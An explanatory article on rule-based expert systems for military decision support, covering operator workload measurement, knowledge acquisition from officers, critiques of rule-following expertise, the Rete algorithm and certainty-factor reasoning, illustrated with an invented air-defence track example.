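# Rule-Based Expert Systems for Military Decision Support and Their Effect on Operator Workload

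## Rule-based expert systems and mental workload

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that applies IF-THEN rules, taken from human specialists, to the facts of a case. The method grew out of artificial intelligence research in the 1960s and 1970s, and its best-known early programs diagnosed infections and worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Armed forces took it up in the 1980s. A typical military use is air defence, where a crew watches a screen full of tracks (objects, such as aircraft, that a sensor system is following) and has to work out which are friendly, civil or dangerous. Much of this sorting follows known criteria, which a computer can apply faster than a person can. Designers hoped that relieving operators of the routine cases would leave them more attention for the hard ones.

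### The parts of the program

The knowledge base is the stored set of rules. Working memory holds the system's facts about the current situation, and the inference engine matches rules to facts and draws conclusions. A hypothetical rule for a warship might be: IF a track has not answered an IFF query AND it is outside every civil air route AND it is closing on the ship, THEN rank it as a possible threat. (IFF, identification friend or foe, is a radio query that friendly aircraft carry equipment to answer.) Once working memory contains all three facts about a track, the inference engine adds the fact that the track is a possible threat, which other rules can then use.

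*Handbook for Operating the OWLKNEST Technology* (Harris, Hill and colleagues, 1992) describes a US Army tool that helps analysts choose a method for measuring operator workload. The program starts by giving all 38 methods in its knowledge base the top confidence value, 8. It then asks the analyst about staff, time, equipment and the aims of the study. One group of rules sets a method's value to 0 if the analyst lacks the means to use it. A second group lowers the value of each remaining method to 5 if it suits the study only moderately, or to 2 if it suits the study poorly. The analyst can ask to see the rule behind a question.

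The Army's team bought a commercial inference engine and supplied the rules. This separation of engine and rules is the main difference between an expert system and a conventional program, in which the decision criteria and the order of the steps are written together in the code, so changing a criterion means changing the program. In an expert system, a specialist should be able to read a rule, object to it and have it replaced. In practice, programmers were usually still needed, because rules have their own strict syntax and someone has to connect the system to everything around it.

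Nobody writes the criteria for a model trained on data. In an example from *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a trained system identifies a missile by how closely the object matches things labelled "missile" in its training data. A rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to predict and explain, though less useful where the assessment depends on variables that nobody can encode. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data. Written rules have a version of the same problem, since specialists can only write rules for situations they have thought of.

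### Advising and acting

Some expert systems only make a recommendation and leave the decision to an operator. Others act on their conclusions, and the operator's job becomes supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology* (Martin, 1986), a review for the US Air Force, describes plans for both kinds in Pilot's Associate, a set of four expert systems for the cockpit. The tactical planning manager would recommend a course of action to the pilot, while the systems status manager would detect a failing aircraft system and try to transfer its function to another one.

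Operators need to check a system's advice, but they may not do so. The ICRC describes how, when one system combines several steps of analysis into a single output, the operator can only approve or reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, then makes approval the more likely outcome. A system meant only to advise may therefore come close to acting in practice. The ICRC is mainly concerned with trained systems. A rule-based system can at least display the rule it applied, but an operator with four seconds to spare may not read it.

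### Routine and complex decisions

*Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols, and other distinctions* (Rasmussen, 1983) is the usual source for more precise definitions of "routine" and "complex" than "easy" and "hard". It divides human performance into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little deliberate attention, such as keeping a cursor on a moving blip. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, such as calling an aircraft on the radio when it has not answered IFF. Knowledge-based behaviour starts when no stored procedure fits, and the person has to reason from a goal and an understanding of how the situation works, testing plans mentally before acting on one.

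An operator can process the same piece of information at different levels. In *Rasmussen*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Glasgow, Johnson explains Rasmussen's "signs" as indications of the state of the environment that activate a stored action, and his "symbols" as items that a person can process formally. To an operator following the drill, a missing IFF reply is a sign. It becomes a symbol when the operator starts to ask whether the aircraft's or the ship's equipment has failed, or whether someone is staying silent on purpose.

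A decision is routine if rule-based behaviour can settle it and complex if it needs knowledge-based behaviour. Which decisions are routine depends on the person, because a veteran may recognise at once a situation that a newcomer has to reason through from scratch. An expert system automates the rule-based level, where Johnson's notes list three errors, namely misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule and recalling the right rule incorrectly. A computer will not misremember a rule, but it can still make the other two errors. The notes also list workload as a source of error at the knowledge-based level, which is the best reason to relieve people working there.

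The way the system presents its output also affects workload. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, argue that an interface should support all three levels without forcing a person to a higher one than the task demands. An expert system violates that principle if a track's threat ranking jumps and the operator has to work out why before making a decision that could otherwise have been made by following a drill.

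### Measuring mental workload

Mental workload, also called cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited attention and reasoning that a task takes up. Harris and colleagues define operator workload in terms of the interaction between the work a task imposes and the operator's capacity to perform it, so thirty tracks may be comfortable for one operator and far too many for another. They also describe two ways in which workload measures differ: sensitivity, which is how well a measure separates different levels of workload, and diagnosticity, which is how well it shows where the load comes from, such as perception, thought or physical control.

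The most familiar measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance (how well the operator thinks the task went), effort and frustration. In the full version the operator also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The overall score is

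$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$, from 0 to 100, and $w_i$ is the number of times the operator picked that scale. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings.

An unweighted average can hide an important shift from one type of workload to another. If a new system cuts temporal demand by 30 points because operators no longer sort tracks by hand, but raises mental demand by 30 because they now check the sorting, the average does not change. The questionnaire also relies on memory and gives a single score for a watch that may have included twenty dull minutes and one frantic one. The performance scale records operators' opinions of how well they did, which may be wrong.

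Secondary tasks measure workload without relying on the operator's memory. The experimenter gives the operator a small extra job, such as responding to a tone or estimating a time interval, and treats slower or poorer answers as evidence that the main task has left less spare capacity. The extra job adds to the load, though, and some operators will neglect it while others neglect the radar screen. It may also fail to detect overload, because an operator can do well on a listening task while having more to look at than they can manage. Embedded secondary tasks, which are already part of the job, such as answering routine radio calls, intrude less.

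Physiological measures can be recorded throughout a task without requiring the operator to answer questions. The Army tool's list includes heart rate and its variability, blink rate, eye movement, pupil measures and evoked potentials, which are the brain's electrical responses to a stimulus. A change in these signals does not necessarily reflect a change in mental effort, because heart rate also rises with exertion and fear, and pupils respond to the brightness of the display.

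An operator who has stopped checking the system's output might score low on all of these workload measures and still make wrong decisions. A study that aims to show a benefit therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as workload, and preferably also situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

### The claim about workload

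In "Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 9 No. 1, 1988), Thomas Laffey and four colleagues, citing Turner (1986), gave reduced cognitive load as the main reason for using a real-time expert system, one that must respond while events are still unfolding. Martin had written in 1986 that the success of expert systems in the cockpit would most likely depend on how rewarding pilots found them, and had listed reduced workload in critical phases of a mission as the first reward.

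Establishing that an expert system achieves its intended purpose requires a comparison. The natural test is to measure the same operators' workload and accuracy with and without the system, keeping the number of tracks constant. Otherwise, a command could use the attention the system frees to assign each operator more tracks, which would raise output without easing anyone's workload.

Researchers still make this claim about systems developed after rule-based expert systems. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that automating battlefield analysis can reduce the cognitive load on decision-makers. The paper proposes a design and reports no measurement of the effect.

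### From the 1980s to the mixed systems of 2026

Cockpit overload was one motive for the early military programmes. Martin begins by describing the growing number of controls and displays in tactical aircraft and the "information overload" of the people flying them. Expert systems looked like a remedy because they had succeeded in civilian use. Chemists routinely used DENDRAL, which had taken about 15 person-years of interviews with specialists to build. XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, reportedly saved the company about $18 million a year.

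DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to spend about $600 million over the first five years of its Strategic Computing Program. The programme's three demonstration projects were a self-driving land vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and a battle management system for use on land and with a Navy carrier task force. DARPA estimated that the vehicle alone would need about 6,500 rules and a computer able to process 7,000 rules a second. Martin tabulated a 1985 catalogue of 179 expert systems from all fields, in which military science came second only to medicine. More than four-fifths were research or demonstration prototypes, and only nine were on sale.

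During the 1990s the term "expert system" fell out of fashion, but the technique became part of ordinary software as rule engines, which companies use to encode their business policies. Something similar happened in military equipment. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that armed forces have used computerised decision aids in processes related to the use of force for decades, including air defence systems that help to detect objects in the sky. Traditional aids typically run on fixed rules, some as simple as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The stakes of such rules are highest in air defence, because in systems such as the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot they can affect what the crew fires at.

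The newest military systems rely heavily on trained models. CSET reported in 2026 that US Combatant Command headquarters around the world had adopted decision support such as the Maven Smart System. An Army corps using Maven had shown that 20 people could do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, though this comparison doesn't show how hard each of the 20 was working. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes a planning trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were rated viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and experienced officers still had to catch hidden assumptions in the software's output. According to the commentary, reviewing a polished plan is a different mental task from building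 one.

Armed forces publish few technical details, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this software still consists of explicit rules. The argument for keeping some rules is that people can read them. Park and colleagues value rules for transparency and consistency with doctrine, and propose combining them with trained models in one planning system. Outside the military, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways to couple a language model with a rule engine, including five about which one controls the other. Coupling them is attractive because the model handles text well and the rule engine supplies conclusions with proofs. In some of the study's measurements, however, the language model alone did as well as the hybrid, or better.

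## Turning expert judgement into rules

A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer, questions specialists and turns their answers into rules that an inference engine can use. This work is called knowledge acquisition. Specialists seldom write the rules themselves. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account of an early medical expert system, describes engineers helping experts to build a program that other people later use. In a military project, the officer who supplies a rule may therefore never meet the operator who acts on it.

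*The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) includes two British papers on building advisers for naval helicopter crews. In one, Ellis and colleagues repeat a common description of knowledge acquisition as the "classical bottleneck" of such projects, because it takes many hours of an expert's time.

### Choosing and questioning the experts

An engineer first has to decide whose judgement the rules should reproduce. Relying on one specialist is quicker and tends to give consistent rules, but it copies that person's habits and blind spots. For equipment still under development, there may be no suitable expert. Clare and colleagues, in the other helicopter paper in the Taylor and Reising collection, were designing for a crew that would fly after the year 2000. They point out that an experienced officer is not yet an expert in operating a future system. He has to imagine how he would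 use it, and his answers about one part of the job may not fit his answers about another. They therefore combined what operators knew about the tasks with what developers knew about the components and what requirements staff knew about the missions.

Engineers usually read the manuals before they interview anyone. In *Designing for Performance*, Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993) studied weapons directors, the controllers aboard AWACS radar aircraft who guide fighters towards hostile aircraft. The team began with handbooks, student guides and charts of the steps in an interception. In three further sessions, an interviewer asked a director how they mentally organised the task, and drew the answer as a map of circled concepts joined by labelled arrows. The maps made sense to the people at the session, but others often found the links arbitrary, so some of the context was lost before anyone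 had written a rule.

General questions tend to bring general answers, so engineers also ask about particular cases. In *Validation and Application of COGNET Model of Human-Computer Interaction*, Zachary, Ryder and colleagues (1990) worked with US Navy tactical coordinators, the officers who run a submarine hunt from an aircraft. Five experienced officers carried out simulated hunts while a computer logged the symbols on the screen and the officers' actions, about 400 per hunt. The researchers then replayed each hunt and asked the officer to describe their thoughts and intentions. This leaves officers free to concentrate during the hunt, though it also gives them a chance to make their reasoning sound neater than it was.

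The log lets an engineer compare the officer's account with what the officer did. In *Modeling the Acquisition and Representation of Knowledge for Distributed Tactical Decision Making*, Hamill and Stewart (1986) warned that people do not necessarily do what they think or say they do when they solve problems. They were building an interview system for naval commanders at Johns Hopkins University.

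Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding the judgements and shifts of attention behind a task, rather than its visible steps. One such method, the critical decision method, starts from a real incident. Gary Klein's research company developed it with fire commanders, whose decisions often depended on subtle signs that they struggled to put into words. Klinger and colleagues used it with 13 weapons directors. Each director described an incident that had challenged his or her skills, then worked with the interviewer to put the events on a timeline and fill in the gaps. The interviewer went back over the timeline and asked more specifically what the director had been attending to, which cues had mattered, what they had implied and which options the director had considered.

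These interviews revealed details that a manual would be unlikely to mention. The directors did not trust the computer's geometry for an interception and worked it out themselves. They also found the rules of engagement, a command's orders on when force may be used, clear in wartime but sometimes confusing at other times. The team used these findings to redesign the directors' displays, not to write rules. It also accepted that memories of such incidents are not perfectly reliable.

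Some knowledge may not come out in an interview. Ellis and colleagues found that anti-submarine experts had trouble describing how they saw a tactical situation in enough detail for a program, and called the task "difficult, if not impossible". The team traced most of its prototype's faults to a poor representation of the situation, so it took snapshots of a simulated flight. For each sonobuoy, a floating sensor that listens for submarines, the team recorded a set of measurements and whether the officer had chosen to monitor that buoy.

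The researchers used a repertory grid, a technique from psychology that groups items with similar ratings, to arrange the buoys in a tree. The expert saw from the tree that the groups matched the buoys' positions in the barrier, with some at the centre and others at the edge, which had not been apparent from the numbers alone. A second statistical analysis could not fully separate the buoys that the officer had monitored from the rest. The team took this as a sign that its measurements did not capture everything the officer was using. It also labelled one case on the resulting chart as an operator mistake. When an expert departs from the pattern, an engineer often has to decide whether the expert made a mistake or the rule lacks a condition.

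### From a statement to a rule

The following interview statement, from an air-defence officer, is invented:

> "Anything that comes off that coast fast and low and won't talk to us, I worry about. Not the oil company's planes in the morning, because half of them never answer. If it's been a tense week, I worry sooner. And if he turns away when we warn him, I usually let it go."

An engineer might turn the officer's judgement into this rule: IF a track came from the coast AND its speed is above 300 knots AND its altitude is below 5,000 feet AND it has not answered a radio call, THEN rank it as a possible threat. The rule is clear, and the officer might well approve it. The table lists the parts of the officer's judgement that the rule leaves out.

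| The officer's words | What the rule contains | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| "fast and low" | Two fixed thresholds | Concern about a track at 290 knots that is speeding up and descending |
| "won't talk to us" | No answer to a radio call | The difference between silence after one call and silence after four calls on several frequencies |
| "Not the oil company's planes in the morning" | Nothing, because working memory holds no list of the company's flights | An exception for harmless aircraft |
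| "If it's been a tense week" | Nothing, because no sensor measures tension | A condition that changes how soon the officer worries |
| "if he turns away when we warn him" | Nothing, because the engineer wrote only the conditions for raising the ranking | An exception that would lower it again |
| "usually" | Nothing | The cases in which the officer would not let it go |
| "I worry about" | A ranking as a possible threat | The chance that the officer only meant to watch the track more closely |

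The engineer can repair some of these losses. A link to the oil company's flight schedule would restore the exception for its planes, and a second rule could lower the ranking of a track that turns away. A certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly a rule supports or opposes a conclusion, could preserve some of the meaning of "usually". Tension is harder to restore because someone would have to enter it by hand and keep it up to date. The officer may also have left out conditions that seemed too obvious to mention, such as the absence of a friendly exercise in the area. Nobody can put those in the table, and the engineer may discover them only when the rule gives a bad answer.

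The same kind of qualification arises in real projects. Clare and colleagues report that a ship moving at more than 30 knots is unlikely to be a fishing boat or, in most winds, a yacht, but may be a warship or a modern merchant ship. Their program tries to rule out each possible identity and never treats a match as certain. The designers chose this approach to avoid classing a contact as friendly while there was even a small possibility that it was hostile. That choice depends on which mistake a commander would rather make, not just on knowledge about ships.

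The number of rules in a system can be a misleading measure of how much an expert supplied. In *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms*, Tran, Jain and Abraham used cognitive task analysis in a simplified demonstration of a decision aid for air combat. A mission commander has to send one of two F/A-18 fighters, one already on patrol and the other on the ground, to intercept an enemy aircraft. The system uses four factors: fuel, time to intercept, weapons and danger.

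The paper quotes two rules based on expert knowledge. The score should be low if fuel is too low, the interception would take too long, the fighter has few weapons and the danger is high. It should be high if all four factors are favourable. An accompanying table of prior knowledge has eleven rows, from the worst case to the best. All four factors improve together from each row to the next, so the table doesn't cover mixed cases, such as a fighter with full tanks and no missiles.

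One version of the finished system has 81 rules, one for each combination of three levels of four factors ($3^4 = 81$). A learning procedure then adjusts the rules to fit data. The quoted expert rules cover the two easy extremes, but the rules for the difficult cases, where the factors conflict, depend mainly on this training.

### Testing the rules on new cases

Experts usually recognise their own examples in a draft rule and agree with it. A harder test uses cases they have not discussed. In the system Hamill and Stewart designed, an officer plays one of three commanders, responsible for defence against aircraft, submarines or surface ships. In the first scenario, a naval task group without a carrier faced an opposing group in the Indian Ocean. The officer receives an intelligence estimate, a mission and a list of forces, then writes a plan.

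The officer also specifies "agents", human or automatic helpers that carry out parts of the plan. An automatic agent might be a small rule set that checks incoming messages and brings any marked "Flash", the most urgent kind, straight to the commander. Once the engineers have programmed the plan, they run it in further scenarios, including some where the three commanders' needs conflict. The article describes a promising way to find missing conditions, but it was written a year into the work and reports no test results.

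Zachary and colleagues' model divides a submarine hunt into tasks, each with triggering conditions much like the IF part of a rule. They tested four tasks, including widening the search after a first contact and manoeuvring to use a magnetic detector. In the 11 hunts they had used to build the model, officers began 27 of 30 tasks while the right trigger was active. In six further hunts, officers began 16 of 17 tasks while the right trigger was active.

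The second result is not fully independent, because two of the four officers in those six hunts had also helped to build the model. The two newcomers accounted for only five of the 17 task starts, though the model predicted all five. The scoring also did not count triggers that became active without any officer starting the task. A model could therefore score well by leaving its triggers on for long periods, even though a crew using it would receive many needless prompts. The results are decent evidence that written conditions can capture when these officers act, but little evidence of how often the same conditions would raise a false alarm.

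A failure on one of the original hunts may have been more useful to the team. One officer took a long time to analyse the situation, lost contact with the submarine and never regained it. The model missed both of the tasks he started because it had no provision for a crew losing contact for so long that they had to reassess everything. The researchers proposed adding one.

### Disagreement and written doctrine

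The same study shows roughly how differently experts handle one problem. The five original officers all worked on the same simulated hunt, and in the hour after the first contact they started 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 of the tasks in the model. Some of this spread may not reflect disagreement, because an officer who positions the first sensors differently soon faces a different situation, and repeated attempts at one task count separately. Even so, an engineer who interviewed only the most active officer would have written rather different rules from one who interviewed only the least active.

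The model's fit also varied between officers. Across all their hunts, it predicted every task start for three officers, 92 percent for a fourth and 33 percent for the fifth, who started only three tasks. That officer had the least operational experience and had been away from the job the longest. He may have been out of practice, or he may have used an approach that the model lacked, but the percentages are not enough to tell which.

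Averaging the experts' answers can produce a rule that none of them would defend. Suppose one officer warns an unidentified aircraft at 40 miles, to leave plenty of time for a reply, and another waits until 20 miles, to avoid bothering airliners. A rule to warn at 30 miles gives less time than the first officer wants and bothers more airliners than the second would accept. It is usually better to ask what each expert is trying to achieve and let a commander choose. Hamill and Stewart planned to represent several commanders' knowledge in one system, and left it to experiment to determine which parts were shared and which were personal.

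Hamill and Stewart describe two limits of written doctrine, which seems to avoid the problem because it already has official approval. The more situations doctrine covers, the more the choice among its acceptable actions depends on how each commander sees the situation. Doctrine also favours actions that every unit can carry out, so a capable unit that follows it may do less than it could.

Klinger and colleagues retell an incident that shows how far a commander's judgement can differ from the written rules. An Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed ship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling, closer each time. The lead pilot locked his fire-control radar onto the ships. This was a hostile act under the rules of engagement, and the captain would have been justified in shooting. He held fire because he could not imagine that pilots planning an attack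 would fly in plain view and keep their radars on even while turning away. He decided they were harassing him and prepared the ship to defend itself.

A rule based on the orders would have classed the F-4s as hostile as soon as the radar locked on, while one based on the captain's judgement would have to lower the threat ranking of aircraft that behave conspicuously. An enemy who learned of the second rule could get close by behaving conspicuously. The captain also had a mission to reduce hostilities, and another captain with different instructions might reasonably have fired. Klinger and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the captain's decision was right, so the incident provides no clear correct answer against which to test a rule.

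A language model could speed up rule drafting by turning doctrine or interview transcripts into IF-THEN statements, which an engineer can take to an expert for correction. It cannot recover what the text leaves out. If the officer in the invented interview never mentions friendly exercises, a faithful extraction will omit them too, and an unfaithful one may add a plausible condition that no officer gave. Error rates would be more useful if omitted and invented conditions were counted separately, with particular attention to exceptions. A draft that reproduces 95 percent of a manual's conditions could still be dangerous if the missing 5 percent protect civil aircraft.

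### Do experts follow rules?

Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher at Berkeley, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher there, argued that skilled people mostly have no rules to state. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979), a study of how pilots respond to emergencies, distinguishes "features" of a situation from "aspects". A beginner can read a feature, such as an altitude of 200 feet, off an instrument, but an aspect, such as being high in the landing approach, has meaning only to someone who has flown many landings. According to the brothers, pilots see aspects directly and can give no rule for computing them from the instruments.

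*A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes how a learner becomes an expert. Novices apply rules to features of a situation. Competent performers recognise aspects of it and follow guidelines about them. Proficient performers see the whole situation in light of a goal and so recognise what matters, but still use a remembered principle to choose an action. Experts have met so many situations that each new one immediately suggests a response. The fifth stage, mastery, is expertise without the effort of self-monitoring. If this account is right, an expert who gives an engineer a rule may be remembering what he learned as a student, and the resulting program will perform more like a student than an expert. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) criticises expert systems directly, attributing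 their limits to a misunderstanding of expertise.

Their evidence on flying came from pilot interviews and instruction manuals. They also cited a laboratory experiment in which 24 people had to decide which items to turn over to check an IF-THEN rule. When the items were envelopes and stamps, 22 answered correctly, but only seven did with arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar material makes reasoning easier, but not that people reason without rules. The brothers conceded that no argument in principle ruled out unconscious rules operating on features, though they saw no experimental evidence for them. They also accepted that pilots reason from principles when an emergency is unlike any they remember.

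The 1980 paper describes a study of judges that bears more directly on knowledge acquisition. The judges followed published guidelines when they set bail and passed sentence in a laboratory, but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers when researchers observed them unobtrusively in court. Military officers who answer an engineer's questions in an office might likewise describe doctrine even where their practice differs from it.

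Like the brothers, Klein holds in his theory of recognition-primed decisions that experience matters more than analysis. Fire commanders told his team that they never compared options and often carried out the first action that came to mind. In Klein's account, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical, and so knows a typical response and what to expect next. The person may imagine how events would unfold before acting, and settles for a workable action without looking for the best one. This theory too rests largely on what people say about their own decisions, and someone who rejected an alternative in half a second may not remember doing so.

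Klein's account gives the knowledge engineer more to work with than the brothers' does. Experts who cannot state a general rule may still remember which cues stood out in a particular incident and what they expected to happen next, and the critical decision method is designed to collect these memories. Klein's theory also implies that more effort should go into the IF part of a rule than the THEN part, because the IF part is usually much harder to get right. Klinger and colleagues observe that standing procedures and rules of engagement specify what weapons directors should do in most situations, once they have worked out what the situation is.

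Builders of expert systems replied to the brothers that a program with enough of an expert's knowledge can reach the same answer without imitating human thought. A pilot may see at a glance that he is too high, while a program compares altitude with distance from the runway, and both can be right. Engineers had also extracted useful rules that were in no textbook. For PUFF, a program that interprets lung tests, they did this by working intensively with a single physiologist.

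The reply is sound but limited. It makes the psychology of experts largely irrelevant to whether a program works, but it leaves the test cases as the only way to tell. If an officer is responding to something that nobody has recorded, a rule based on other signs may agree with him throughout the tests because those signs happened to accompany it, but the rule will go wrong when they no longer do.

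Copying an expert's answers also leaves out the reasons for them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, which examines the medical program MYCIN, argues that rules linking symptoms to diagnoses compress a deeper understanding of disease, which people need in order to modify the system. The same problem affects the rule that a ship travelling at more than 30 knots is unlikely to be a fishing boat. It works as long as fishing boats are slow, but someone who inherits the program without knowing why the threshold is 30 has no good way to decide whether it should now be 35.

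## How the rules reach a recommendation

An inference engine works in a loop, which *Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes for the rule language OPS5. The engine compares the IF part of every rule with the facts in working memory, selects one rule that matches, and carries out its THEN part, which may add, change or remove a fact. The change may satisfy other rules, so the engine goes back to matching, and it halts when no rule applies.

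Suppose a warship's radar picks up a track 60 km away, flying straight at the ship at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 240 seconds. The ship's system, which is invented, has four rules on whether a track is hostile:

- IF the track has not answered an IFF query, THEN it is hostile (0.4).
- IF the track is outside its assigned corridor, THEN it is hostile (0.5).
- IF the track is descending as an attacking aircraft would, THEN it is hostile (0.6).
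- IF a friendly flight is due back from that direction, THEN it is hostile (-0.5).

The numbers are certainty factors, and the minus sign means the last rule counts against the conclusion. Another rule recommends engagement if the combined figure is above 0.80, a threshold that someone in the command or the design team has to choose. The track goes to an operator if the figure is below that threshold.

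### Chaining and choosing between rules

A forward-chaining engine starts from the facts and works towards conclusions. When the unanswered IFF query enters working memory, the first rule applies and assigns some degree of belief to the conclusion that the track is hostile. The engagement rule can then use that conclusion. Forward chaining suits air defence because radar data arrive whether or not anyone has asked a question.

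Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the track is hostile, the engine looks for rules that conclude "hostile" and then tries to establish their conditions, if necessary by asking someone, as MYCIN did with doctors. On the ship, backward chaining would help choose the next check, since it would show that nobody had yet looked at the list of returning flights. A system can combine forward and backward chaining, using new data to start the reasoning and a backward search to find missing facts.

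Several rules may apply at once. Forgy calls the complete list the conflict set. Each entry pairs a rule with the facts that satisfied it, so one rule can appear once for every track that fits. Most engines rank the entries by a few general criteria. They normally don't apply the same rule twice to the same facts, because doing so could cause an endless loop. They may give priority to a rule that matched a recent fact, or to one with more conditions, since a rule with more conditions is probably an exception to a broader one. Many engines also let the programmer give each rule a priority number.

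For example, one rule might call for a radio warning to any silent track outside its corridor, while another might say that if a returning flight is due, it should be contacted first on its own frequency. Both apply to the track at 60 km. An engine that selects the rule with more conditions will contact the flight first, which is probably what an officer would want. But the number of conditions is only a rough guide to which rule is better, and the engine can select a badly written rule because it has more conditions.

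The four rules about hostility all act instead of competing in this way, and the system combines their certainty factors. MYCIN's builders recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they adopted this approach because their medical experts kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The rules in DENDRAL, the chemistry program, had been categorical, and the team had arranged them so that contradictory evidence never arose.

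### How Rete avoids rechecking every rule

Matching can take most of a program's running time, and Forgy mentions systems where it took more than nine-tenths. According to *The Rete Algorithm*, in the manual for the rule engine Jess, the simplest method makes on the order of $RF^P$ comparisons per cycle, where $R$ is the number of rules, $F$ the number of facts and $P$ the average number of conditions in a rule. With 100 rules, 300 facts and three conditions per rule, that is 2.7 billion comparisons, nearly all of which would give the same result as in the previous cycle.

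Rete saves the earlier results. Before the program runs, a compiler turns the IF parts of the rules into a network of small tests, and rules that share a test share that part of the network. When a fact changes, the engine sends only the change through the network, marked as an addition or a deletion. The first tests look at one fact at a time, for instance whether it reports a missing IFF reply. Later tests join facts, such as a missing reply and a corridor error for the same track, and store partial matches until the missing facts arrive. When the track at 60 km begins to descend, the engine tests the new fact against the stored matches without rechecking the rest of working memory. LispWorks' *Forward Chaining Algorithm* notes that the large gain in speed depends on relatively few objects changing in each cycle. A radar that updates every track on every sweep can change many objects per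 cycle, so designers may prefer to do the geometry in ordinary code and pass the rules a new fact only when something significant changes, such as when a track starts to descend.

### Combining the evidence

If two rules both support a conclusion, with certainty factors $a$ and $b$, the combined value is

$$a + b(1 - a)$$

The second rule removes a fraction $b$ of the doubt that the first one left. If one rule supports the conclusion and the other opposes it, the combined value is

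$$\frac{a + b}{1 - \min(|a|, |b|)}$$

Suppose the four facts about the track arrive in this order:

| Distance | Time left | New fact | Rule's certainty factor | Combined value | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 240 s | No IFF reply | 0.4 | 0.40 | Refer to operator |
| 57.5 km | 230 s | Outside assigned corridor | 0.5 | 0.70 | Refer to operator |
| 40 km | 160 s | Attack-like descent | 0.6 | 0.88 | Engage |
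| 37.5 km | 150 s | Friendly flight due back | -0.5 | 0.76 | Refer to operator |

The third value is $0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.88$, and the fourth is $(0.88 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.76$. The order in which the evidence arrives does not affect the final value, but it does affect the recommendations made before then. The system recommends engagement for ten seconds only because the message about the returning flight came last. If the system can fire without an operator's approval, it could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft in that time.

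MYCIN's first formula subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, which would have given this track 0.38. The team changed the formula in about 1977 because a single opposing rule could cancel any number of supporting ones. In their example, eight or nine rules bring the support to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 cuts it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN ignored a conclusion. The new formula gives 0.99 for the same evidence. That makes sense for independent laboratory findings, but an air-defence designer might want one very good sign that an aircraft is friendly to outweigh many suspicious circumstances. The new formula prevents this, so the designer needs a separate rule that removes such a track from the calculation.

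Facts can be uncertain too, so the system multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its condition (Heckerman, 2016, *The Certainty-Factor Model*). If the radar's height readings are poor and the system gives the descent a certainty of only 0.5, the third rule contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The combined certainty from the first three rules then reaches only 0.79, and the system never recommends engagement.

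### Deadlines, stale facts and retracted conclusions

A doctor using MYCIN usually had time to answer another question, but the track comes 250 metres closer every second. If the ship must launch its missile with at least 60 seconds left, the decision has to come within the first 180 of the 240 seconds, and only 100 of those 180 remain when the descent begins. The system needs a usable answer at every moment, and its designers have to decide what happens if the deadline passes before the system has finished applying its rules.

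A system can save time by skipping questions whose answers can't affect its conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how Jerry Wallis multiplied the certainty factors along a chain of causes before following it. If three links have values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, even a certain fact at the start supports the conclusion at only 0.196, which is below the 0.2 cutoff, so the system doesn't need to ask about that fact. The ship's system could similarly skip a twenty-second check when neither answer could move the track across 0.80.

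Facts also become less reliable as they age. A position that is 10 seconds old is off by 2.5 km, and an IFF query that went unanswered at 60 km is weak evidence of whether the pilot would answer at 35 km. A rule therefore needs a time limit in its IF part, such as "no reply in the last 10 seconds", and the system has to delete expired facts.

Repeated queries can cause an error if each unanswered one enters working memory as a new fact, because the first rule will then apply to each of them. The combined value rises from 0.40 after the first query to 0.64, 0.78 and then 0.87 after the fourth. The system would recommend engagement based only on silence, although one broken transponder (the aircraft's answering radio) would explain all four failures to reply. The engine's ban on using the same facts twice doesn't prevent this, because each unanswered query is stored as a different fact. Storing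 a single fact for each track, "no reply so far", avoids the error.

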